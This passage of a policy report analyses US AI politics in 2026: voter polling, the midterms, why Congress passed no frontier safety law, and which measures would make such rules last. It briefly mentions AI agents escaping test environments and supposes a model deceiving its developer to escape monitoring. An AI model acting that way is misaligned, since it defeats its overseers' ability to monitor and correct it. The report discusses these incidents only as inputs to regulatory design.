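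Voters' concern also depends on the kind of harm. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an October poll in which 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, a larger share than saw illegal immigration or foreign competition for jobs as a threat. Fewer, 62%, feared that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future. Fewer people also expect to be hurt themselves. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that 27% of workers in Gallup's September survey worried that technology would make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

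Privacy rarely comes up in the preemption debate, but in a Fox News poll from April, more people thought AI hurt privacy (63%) than thought it hurt job creation (56%) (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Data centres are unpopular too, though the level of opposition depends on the question asked. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed having one nearby, whereas the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed and 30% neutral.

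| Harm | How many people worry | Sign that it moved votes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 84% see a threat to workers; 27% of workers fear for their own job | Perhaps, as part of the economy, but surveys don't separate the two |
| Local data centres | 49% to about 70% oppose one nearby | Yes: ballot measures |
| Loss of privacy | 63% think AI hurts privacy | None in these surveys |
| Loss of control or human extinction | 62% fear loss of control; 73% are concerned about survival | None in these surveys |

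Voters who care about AI also have no obvious party to support. When ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked in October which party people trusted more on AI, 26% chose the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. Another 49% trusted neither, a higher share than on any of the other twelve subjects in the poll. The Annenberg centre sees an opportunity for whichever party can convince the public that it has the right approach. Until one does, a legislator who ignores frontier risk gives the other party little advantage.

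A real disaster might change this quickly. A pollster quoted by The Argument compared AI with abortion. Surveys before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it. Another participant worried that only "a crisis" could make AI matter as much to voters. If so, the 2026 warnings weren't enough.

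### AI in the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3 and will take control in January 2027. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The economy was the main reason, according to exit polls. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's poll were most concerned with economic issues and strongly preferred Democrats on them.

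AI mattered most where voters could decide on a particular data centre. In the 41 local contests on data centres, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed them and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. According to Mills, Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told a Newsweek webinar that Democrats and Republicans voted much the same way in the places that restricted data centres.

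The anger went beyond electricity and water. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" places where nobody works, and some wondered if the buildings would help companies spy on them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters say they were losing control of a world that was changing too fast. This sounds a little like the fear behind frontier safety rules. But these voters could only use the ballot to stop a building, not to demand incident reports from OpenAI.

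The midterms helped frontier rules mostly by accident. Voters unhappy about prices gave control of the committees and the voting schedule to a party more willing to regulate AI. That could matter a great deal to a frontier bill, but the new majority can't infer from the election which duties to impose or whether to let states go further.

### How well Leicht's prediction held up

Leicht predicted in late 2025 that growing concern would not make frontier policy more likely, and that warning shots would not be enough. The second prediction has been right so far, since Mythos, Fable 5 and the escaped agents did not lead to a binding federal frontier statute. The main federal AI law of this period, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, deals with intimate images, and Congress passed it a year before Mythos.

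The first half looks wrong. After Mythos, two House members from opposite parties wrote detailed frontier rules, senators began negotiating over similar ones, and the White House ordered testing that it would probably have rejected in January. A federal statute was still unlikely in autumn 2026, but it was surely more likely than a year earlier. The Illinois legislature also passed its audit requirement in May, a month after Mythos, though it was building on older state laws and might have passed the requirement anyway.

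Leicht expects that negotiators would strip frontier clauses out of other groups' bills. This may be properly tested in 2027, if Democrats put frontier rules into a larger package that also covers jobs and data centres.

### Why the warnings didn't produce a law

The simplest explanation is timing. The July disclosures came just before the summer recess, and legislators then had a few weeks before they left to campaign. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, mentioned the tight schedule when he said he didn't see an AI bill reaching a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Eight months is also a short time to create a new regulatory scheme, given that the oil spill law took 17 months.

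But Congress can move faster when its leaders want to. After the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a major corporate accounting law, in less than eight months. 2002 was also a midterm year, and each party controlled one chamber. Enron had left thousands of employees without their savings, and a second huge accounting scandal, at WorldCom, broke that June. The midterm calendar can therefore explain why an AI bill without victims didn't get priority, but it didn't make passing one impossible. Some senators also doubted that the odds would improve after the election. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said an AI bill would certainly be impossible before the midterms and probably impossible in the weeks after them.

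Party conflict alone doesn't explain much, because the public isn't very divided. In the October poll described by 商傳媒, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter AI regulation. Congress didn't split neatly along party lines either. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected Trump's "hoax" label, although he wanted industry to take the lead. The main problem was that neither party had agreed on a plan. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth at that week's policy lunch, even as the industry was issuing warnings.

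Senate rules make this worse, since most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* calculated that Republicans would need about seven Democratic senators for a preemption deal, and described no deal as the most likely outcome.

Preemption made those seven votes harder to find. Maria Cantwell objected to overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, and some safety advocates who liked the House bill's federal duties opposed what it took from the states. But narrower bills didn't become law either. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme could work without overriding any state law, as could a House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch" for powerful models. Including preemption loses Democratic votes, while the industry and Republican leaders have little reason to help pass a bill without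 it. Preemption therefore made one kind of deal difficult, but it can't be the whole reason Congress passed nothing.

Trump's opposition probably explains more. In September he wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-regulate" and that the industry had overstated the danger of AI wiping out humanity. Trump never had to veto a frontier bill, because his allies decided which bills reached the floor.

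Unlike the other explanations, this one also accounts for why the executive branch kept acting while Congress didn't. The administration set up voluntary testing, restricted Fable 5, and in late September got several companies to sign voluntary safety commitments. We would expect that pattern if the president wanted to keep his own discretion, but not if the obstacle were only a short calendar or a dispute over state law. His measures may also have helped close the window in the way Kingdon describes, since Republicans could point to them as proof that the government was already dealing with the problem.

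Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump handled AI. This carried little political risk for him because so few people voted on the subject, so voters' priorities remain part of the explanation. The warnings reached officials who were already following AI closely, and some changed their minds, but nobody in the Republican leadership had reason to think that blocking a frontier bill would lose the party seats.

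Some of these explanations will be easier to tell apart in 2027. Democratic leaders will have a full year and control over which bills get a vote, so they can't blame a short session or a hostile Speaker. If they send Trump a frontier bill and he vetoes it, that will suggest he was the main obstacle. If they can't agree on a bill because some want federal law to block stricter state rules and others want to let states go further, preemption will have mattered more than it appeared to in 2026.

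## What would make frontier safety rules last

A later Congress can repeal a frontier safety law passed in 2027, and officials could stop enforcing it well before then. To last, a rule has to stay in force and be enforced even after the public loses interest or power changes hands. Most research on how laws last concerns benefits and spending programmes, so it applies only partly to AI.

### Why some laws outlive their supporters

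In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several major American reforms after they became law, including changes to taxes, farm subsidies and airline regulation. These reforms were meant to help the general public, had no powerful interest group behind them and often had one against them, as Kelman (2008) explains in a column on the book. Frontier safety rules fit that description well.

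Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the old network of officials and lobbyists and give people new interests to defend. Airline deregulation did both. Congress closed the agency that had protected established airlines from competition, and the airlines then spent heavily on new route networks, so restoring the old regulation would have been expensive. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but the same committees kept writing tax law, the same lobbyists kept visiting them, and the tax breaks gradually returned.

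A law can change politics in ways that affect its own survival, which political scientists call policy feedback. *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act* gives Social Security as an example. Republican officials opposed it at first, but its recipients became a political force that made both parties protect it. Partisan conflict may now interrupt this process, according to the paper.

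Galvin and Thurston (2018) argue in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool* that most policies don't generate such support. Even Medicare, which Patashnik and Zelizer call a tremendous political success, did not lead Congress to extend coverage to other groups, though some of its sponsors had hoped it would. Policy feedback may therefore keep a modest frontier law in place without strengthening it.

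No one receives a pension or similar payment from frontier safety rules, so the rules would need other defenders. The most likely are people who work with the rules, such as auditors and company safety staff, and developers that have already paid to comply and don't want rivals to avoid the same cost.

Elections are the main danger to frontier safety rules. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) tracked what later Congresses did to federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They found that changes in Congress's partisan make-up "have a strong influence on program durability and size" (quoted in Good Authority, *The policy consequences of the 2010 election*). According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, programmes that survive about ten years become harder to cut, partly because interest groups and officials have had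 time to build up around them. A law passed in 2027 would face five congressional elections before it was ten years old.

A reporting duty may last longer than a spending programme because it stays in force without a yearly budget. But the office that reads the reports does need money, and more than half of the federal agencies created after 1946 had closed by 1997.

### Nine ways to protect a rule

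Drafters have at least nine ways to make a frontier rule harder to remove or ignore. The drawbacks and likely objectors listed in the table are judgements.

| Protection | How it works | Main cost | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | State rules still apply if federal ones are weak | Developers face several sets of rules | Developers; supporters of one national standard |
| Keeping existing state laws | Companies go on following duties they already know | Three states keep powers that the others lack | The same groups |
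| Delayed preemption | State duties end only when federal ones work | Two systems overlap for a while | Developers |
| Agency with its own statute and budget | A president can't abolish it by order | Public money or industry fees | The White House, which asked Congress not to create an AI regulator |
| Enforcement by state attorneys general | States can sue when Washington won't | Courts may disagree | Developers; federal officials |
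| Required audits and incident reports | Professionals come to depend on the rule | Fees, and a lobby for more audits | Smaller developers; trade groups |
| Liability | Injured people can sue without an agency's help | It acts only after the harm | Developers |
| Must-pass legislation | Opponents must block a whole budget or defence bill | Little scrutiny of the text | Legislators who oppose unrelated additions |
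| Expiry date on preemption | Congress has to reconsider the ceiling | Less certainty for companies | Developers |

A federal floor protects best against officials who leave a law in place but stop enforcing it. Under a ceiling, state laws would stay displaced even if nobody enforced the federal duties. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which let states keep stricter liability rules, suggests that a floor can last for decades. Bullock argues that developers have a reason to accept a floor, because if states can't respond as serious risks appear, political pressure may build for much heavier regulation than companies would otherwise have faced.

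Keeping existing state laws would require less of Congress, since it could name the three frontier laws and bar all new ones. This worked for chemicals, where Congress spared older state restrictions. If Congress protected only the current text of the frontier laws, those laws would slowly go out of date as the technology changed. If it also protected regulations issued under them, as it did with Proposition 65, New York's AI office could keep its rules current, but Illinois has no agency with a clear power to do the same.

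The history of President Biden's AI order illustrates the case for an agency with its own statute. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), government review of models before release returned 17 months later through a new Trump order, but as a voluntary scheme. Trump's successor could revoke the new order just as quickly.

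A statute alone doesn't make an office independent. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the new Under Secretary for AI Security and could issue or withhold an emergency order whatever the Under Secretary advised. The bill also authorises no general funding. A Niskanen Center podcast describes research by Stuart Kasdin, who found that programmes survive better when Congress funds them through the tax code or as entitlements. Neither method suits a regulator, but fees can give some of the same protection, as they do for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. However, an office that depends on fees from five or six companies may hesitate to upset them.

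State attorneys general answer to their own voters, so a change of president doesn't remove them. The FRONTIER Act would let them sue only after opting in under rules that the Under Secretary might never write. Congress could fix this by letting them opt in with a letter. Developers would then face somewhat less consistent enforcement, though the bill already requires states to give notice of a lawsuit and lets the U.S. Attorney General join it.

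Audit requirements have the best chance of creating policy feedback. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required outside auditors to check public companies' financial controls. Companies complained about the cost for years, and Congress exempted smaller ones in 2010, but large companies still have to comply. Accounting firms earn money from the requirement, so they have good reason to defend it.

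A similar profession is starting to form around AI. In November 2026 the head of Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, complained in Fortune about a loophole in the White House's voluntary accord and asked who would audit the AI auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*). The accounting firm EY was already advising company boards on the accord (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*). Both firms stand to gain from such work, so their interest is little evidence of whether audits reduce risk, but it does suggest that somebody would lobby against repeal.

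Auditors might defend the requirement to hire them more strongly than the requirement to be strict. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by barring payments that depend on an audit's results and by requiring Commerce to revoke the licence of a verifier that misses serious failures. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent than private ones. But a hostile administration could dismiss government assessors more easily, so gaining that independence would make the system less politically durable.

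People can sue for damages without a regulatory agency, as Karen Silkwood's estate did over plutonium contamination. But most AI proposals are vague about liability. A federal framework that OpenAI published in June 2026 supports liability for severe harms in a single principle. Khan, who reviewed the framework, thinks the force of the company's other proposed duties will depend on turning that principle into a workable standard.

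Lawsuits and reporting duties support each other. A jury can more easily compare a company's conduct with its safety framework if the company had to publish one. Damages from a catastrophe could far exceed what a developer can pay, so Congress could require insurance. Insurers would then have their own reason to want honest incident reports.

Attaching a rule to a must-pass bill does more to get it enacted than to make it last. The anti-terrorism rules for chemical plants began in a 2006 spending law but lapsed in 2023, when their renewal came up as a separate bill. Supporters of preemption can use the same route, as House leaders tried to do with the 2025 defence bill.

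Safety rules are most likely to last if the duties are permanent and preemption is temporary. A duty that needed renewal every three years, with a 90% chance each time, would have only a 59% chance of surviving five renewals (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The chemical plant rules were renewed four times but not a fifth. If preemption expired, developers would have to return to Congress and show that the federal system deserved to remain the only one. Developers would prefer permanent preemption and temporary duties, and the June draft compromised by having preemption and federal auditing expire together.

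### Which duties would bind in the first year

Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's framework is that preempting state law before the federal system is ready could leave companies with few binding duties in the meantime. Congress can displace state law with one sentence of legislation, but evaluation methods and qualified assessors take years to develop.

The FRONTIER Act has this problem because its preemption clause takes effect as soon as the bill becomes law. The table assumes that this happens on January 1, 2027, and that courts read the bill as displacing the existing state frontier laws.

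| Federal duty or power | When it starts | What could weaken or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | January 1, 2027 | It covers risk assessments made under a company's safety framework, which federal law doesn't yet require |
| Tell law enforcement within 24 hours of an incident that puts life in imminent danger | January 1, 2027 | Little |
| Emergency orders against a model | January 1, 2027 | A Secretary who doesn't want to use them |
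| Report other critical incidents within 72 hours | When Commerce opens a reporting channel, due by June 30, 2027 | A late channel |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | When a similar channel opens, due on the same day | A late channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register | January 1, 2028 | Little; these start even if the detailed rules are late |
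| Hire a licensed verifier | A year after Commerce licenses the first one able to take the work | Commerce could license nobody |
| Lawsuits by states | Once states can opt in | The rules for opting in have no deadline |

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer finds that its model has been deceiving it to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The state frontier laws would have required a report within 72 hours or 15 days. Under the federal bill, the reporting channel might not exist until the end of June. The developer could wait unless the incident put someone in imminent danger, and it is unclear whether it would have to report the March incident once the channel opened.

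The gap in audits would be smaller, since Illinois's requirement doesn't start until January 2028 either. Licensed verification could take much longer. If Commerce finished its rules on time and issued the first licence at the end of 2027, the largest developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire a verifier, and the first report might come in mid-2029, after Trump has left office. An administration that disliked the system could keep it from starting by licensing no one.

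These dates also hold only if officials meet their deadlines, and Commerce missed its deadline for reviewing state AI laws. Khan offers a closer comparison in the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

Congress could instead end each state duty when the matching federal one starts working. California's incident reporting duty would end when the federal channel opened, and its framework rules would end in January 2028. This follows Bullock's view that preemption should match what the federal government does, but applies it to timing as well as subject matter. Developers would have a reason to help the new office open quickly, whereas immediate preemption gives them a reason to accept delay. They would object that a slow office could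 put off a single national standard indefinitely. A fixed end date for the state duties would prevent that, but it would again leave a gap between state and federal rules if the office wasn't ready by then.

### What the White House accord adds

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and a role for independent board members, and mentions future laws only vaguely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start".

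The accord has no penalties, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out, and at first it had no dates. On December 3 the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
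- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same day, it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The White House says the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That aim responds directly to the summer's escapes from test environments.

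The accord is faster than any statute. Its companies are due to have auditors a year before the FRONTIER Act would require them, even if that bill became law on January 1, 2027. The accord also takes no power from the states. But it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. A weak audit would therefore satisfy the accord.

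Companies that didn't sign the accord, such as Microsoft and Amazon, have no duties under it, while a statute would cover every developer above its thresholds. If a signatory publicly promised an audit and never got one, a regulator might be able to sue it for deceiving the public, but it would be hard to sue over a failure to "aim" for a meeting. Trump or the companies could also drop the accord at any time without a vote.

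The accord could still help a later law. Companies that already pay auditors have less to lose from a requirement to hire them, and they may want competitors to face the same cost. But they could also argue that the accord makes a law unnecessary, as Trump's adviser David Sacks seemed to when he praised the signatories for "accepting responsibility" for safety. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the auditors publish anything embarrassing, since problems that a voluntary audit found and nobody fixed would be a good argument for binding audits.

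### Joining a larger cause or staying narrow

Supporters of frontier rules could try to win more defenders by tying the rules to harms that already have victims, such as chatbot injuries to children. Or they could keep the rules separate and seek votes from both parties. An alliance with child safety groups might help a bill pass, but Leicht expects negotiators to cut the frontier clauses.

Leicht would keep the frontier part of the deal "narrow and strong". He thinks putting SB 53 into federal law wouldn't be enough to persuade safety groups to risk their other alliances. He expects them to need at least light testing of models before release, or rules that apply to whole companies. In return, the groups would have to stop adding clauses on other AI harms. He would leave child safety to a separate bill moving through Congress at the same time, so that legislators who care about it have less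 reason to block the deal.

Votes from both parties would help a frontier safety law last. Berry and colleagues' results suggest that a law is most at risk when a later Congress is very different from the one that passed it. Trump's veto power makes a frontier law less likely before 2029, but one that does pass would probably have Republican supporters who could defend it later.

A narrow law is vulnerable because few people would notice its repeal. Bipartisan support didn't save the chemical plant rules. A federal office could borrow from the broader strategy by handling reports of both catastrophic failures and serious injuries to chatbot users, with separate legal duties for each. Parents' groups would then have a reason to defend the office's budget even when few people were thinking about biological weapons.

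That arrangement also has a drawback, because injuries to users would produce far more reports than catastrophic risks. Officials might spend nearly all their time on those injuries, much like the hypothetical agency that Dean Ball imagined drifting into disputes about schools. To prevent this, Congress could reserve part of the budget for catastrophic risk. It seems sensible to pass the frontier duties in a narrow bill, which legislators could agree on more easily, and broaden the office afterwards, so that more people would miss it if it closed.

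### Correcting mistakes without losing the rule

Durability protects bad rules as well as good ones. If auditors build a business around a checklist, they may defend it long after it has stopped helping them find anything useful. The people most likely to understand why a rule is outdated also tend to profit from keeping or repealing it.

One answer is to put the basic duty in the statute and leave the details to an agency. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework, while the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for it and review them every year. Khan warns that an agency with the freedom to adapt is also open to influence from the companies that know most about the technology. Khan also criticises OpenAI's framework for leaving out the process federal law normally requires, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains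 its decision. The FRONTIER Act includes this process, though that makes the 180-day deadlines harder to meet.

Thresholds that can be lowered as well as raised would also help. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to consider better algorithms and hardware when setting thresholds, but allows only increases. Suppose the computing power needed to build an equally capable model halves each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2027 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2030, well below the threshold. The Under Secretary could identify the problem in the review required every two years, but could not lower the threshold to fix it.

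The bill already delays any threshold change by at least 180 days and applies the change only to future duties. With those safeguards, Congress could let thresholds fall as well as rise. Small developers would object that an official could suddenly bring them under the law, so Congress might set a minimum threshold or exempt companies below a certain size unless tests showed their models were dangerous.

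Scheduled reviews are safer than expiry dates for reporting duties, because the duty continues if Congress ignores the review. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether there are enough licensed verifiers and whether they are independent of the industry. Congress could ask for a similar review of incident reporting, including which incident reports led officials to act. If none had after several years, Congress would have a good reason to change the duty.

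The more damage a mistaken measure would do, the sooner it should expire unless renewed. An unnecessary reporting duty wastes some staff time, while an unnecessary suspension could take a developer's main product off the market. The FRONTIER Act sensibly gives its reporting duties no end date and makes its emergency orders temporary. But its ban on stricter state rules also has no end date, and a mistake there would be especially hard to spot because no state could try stricter rules.
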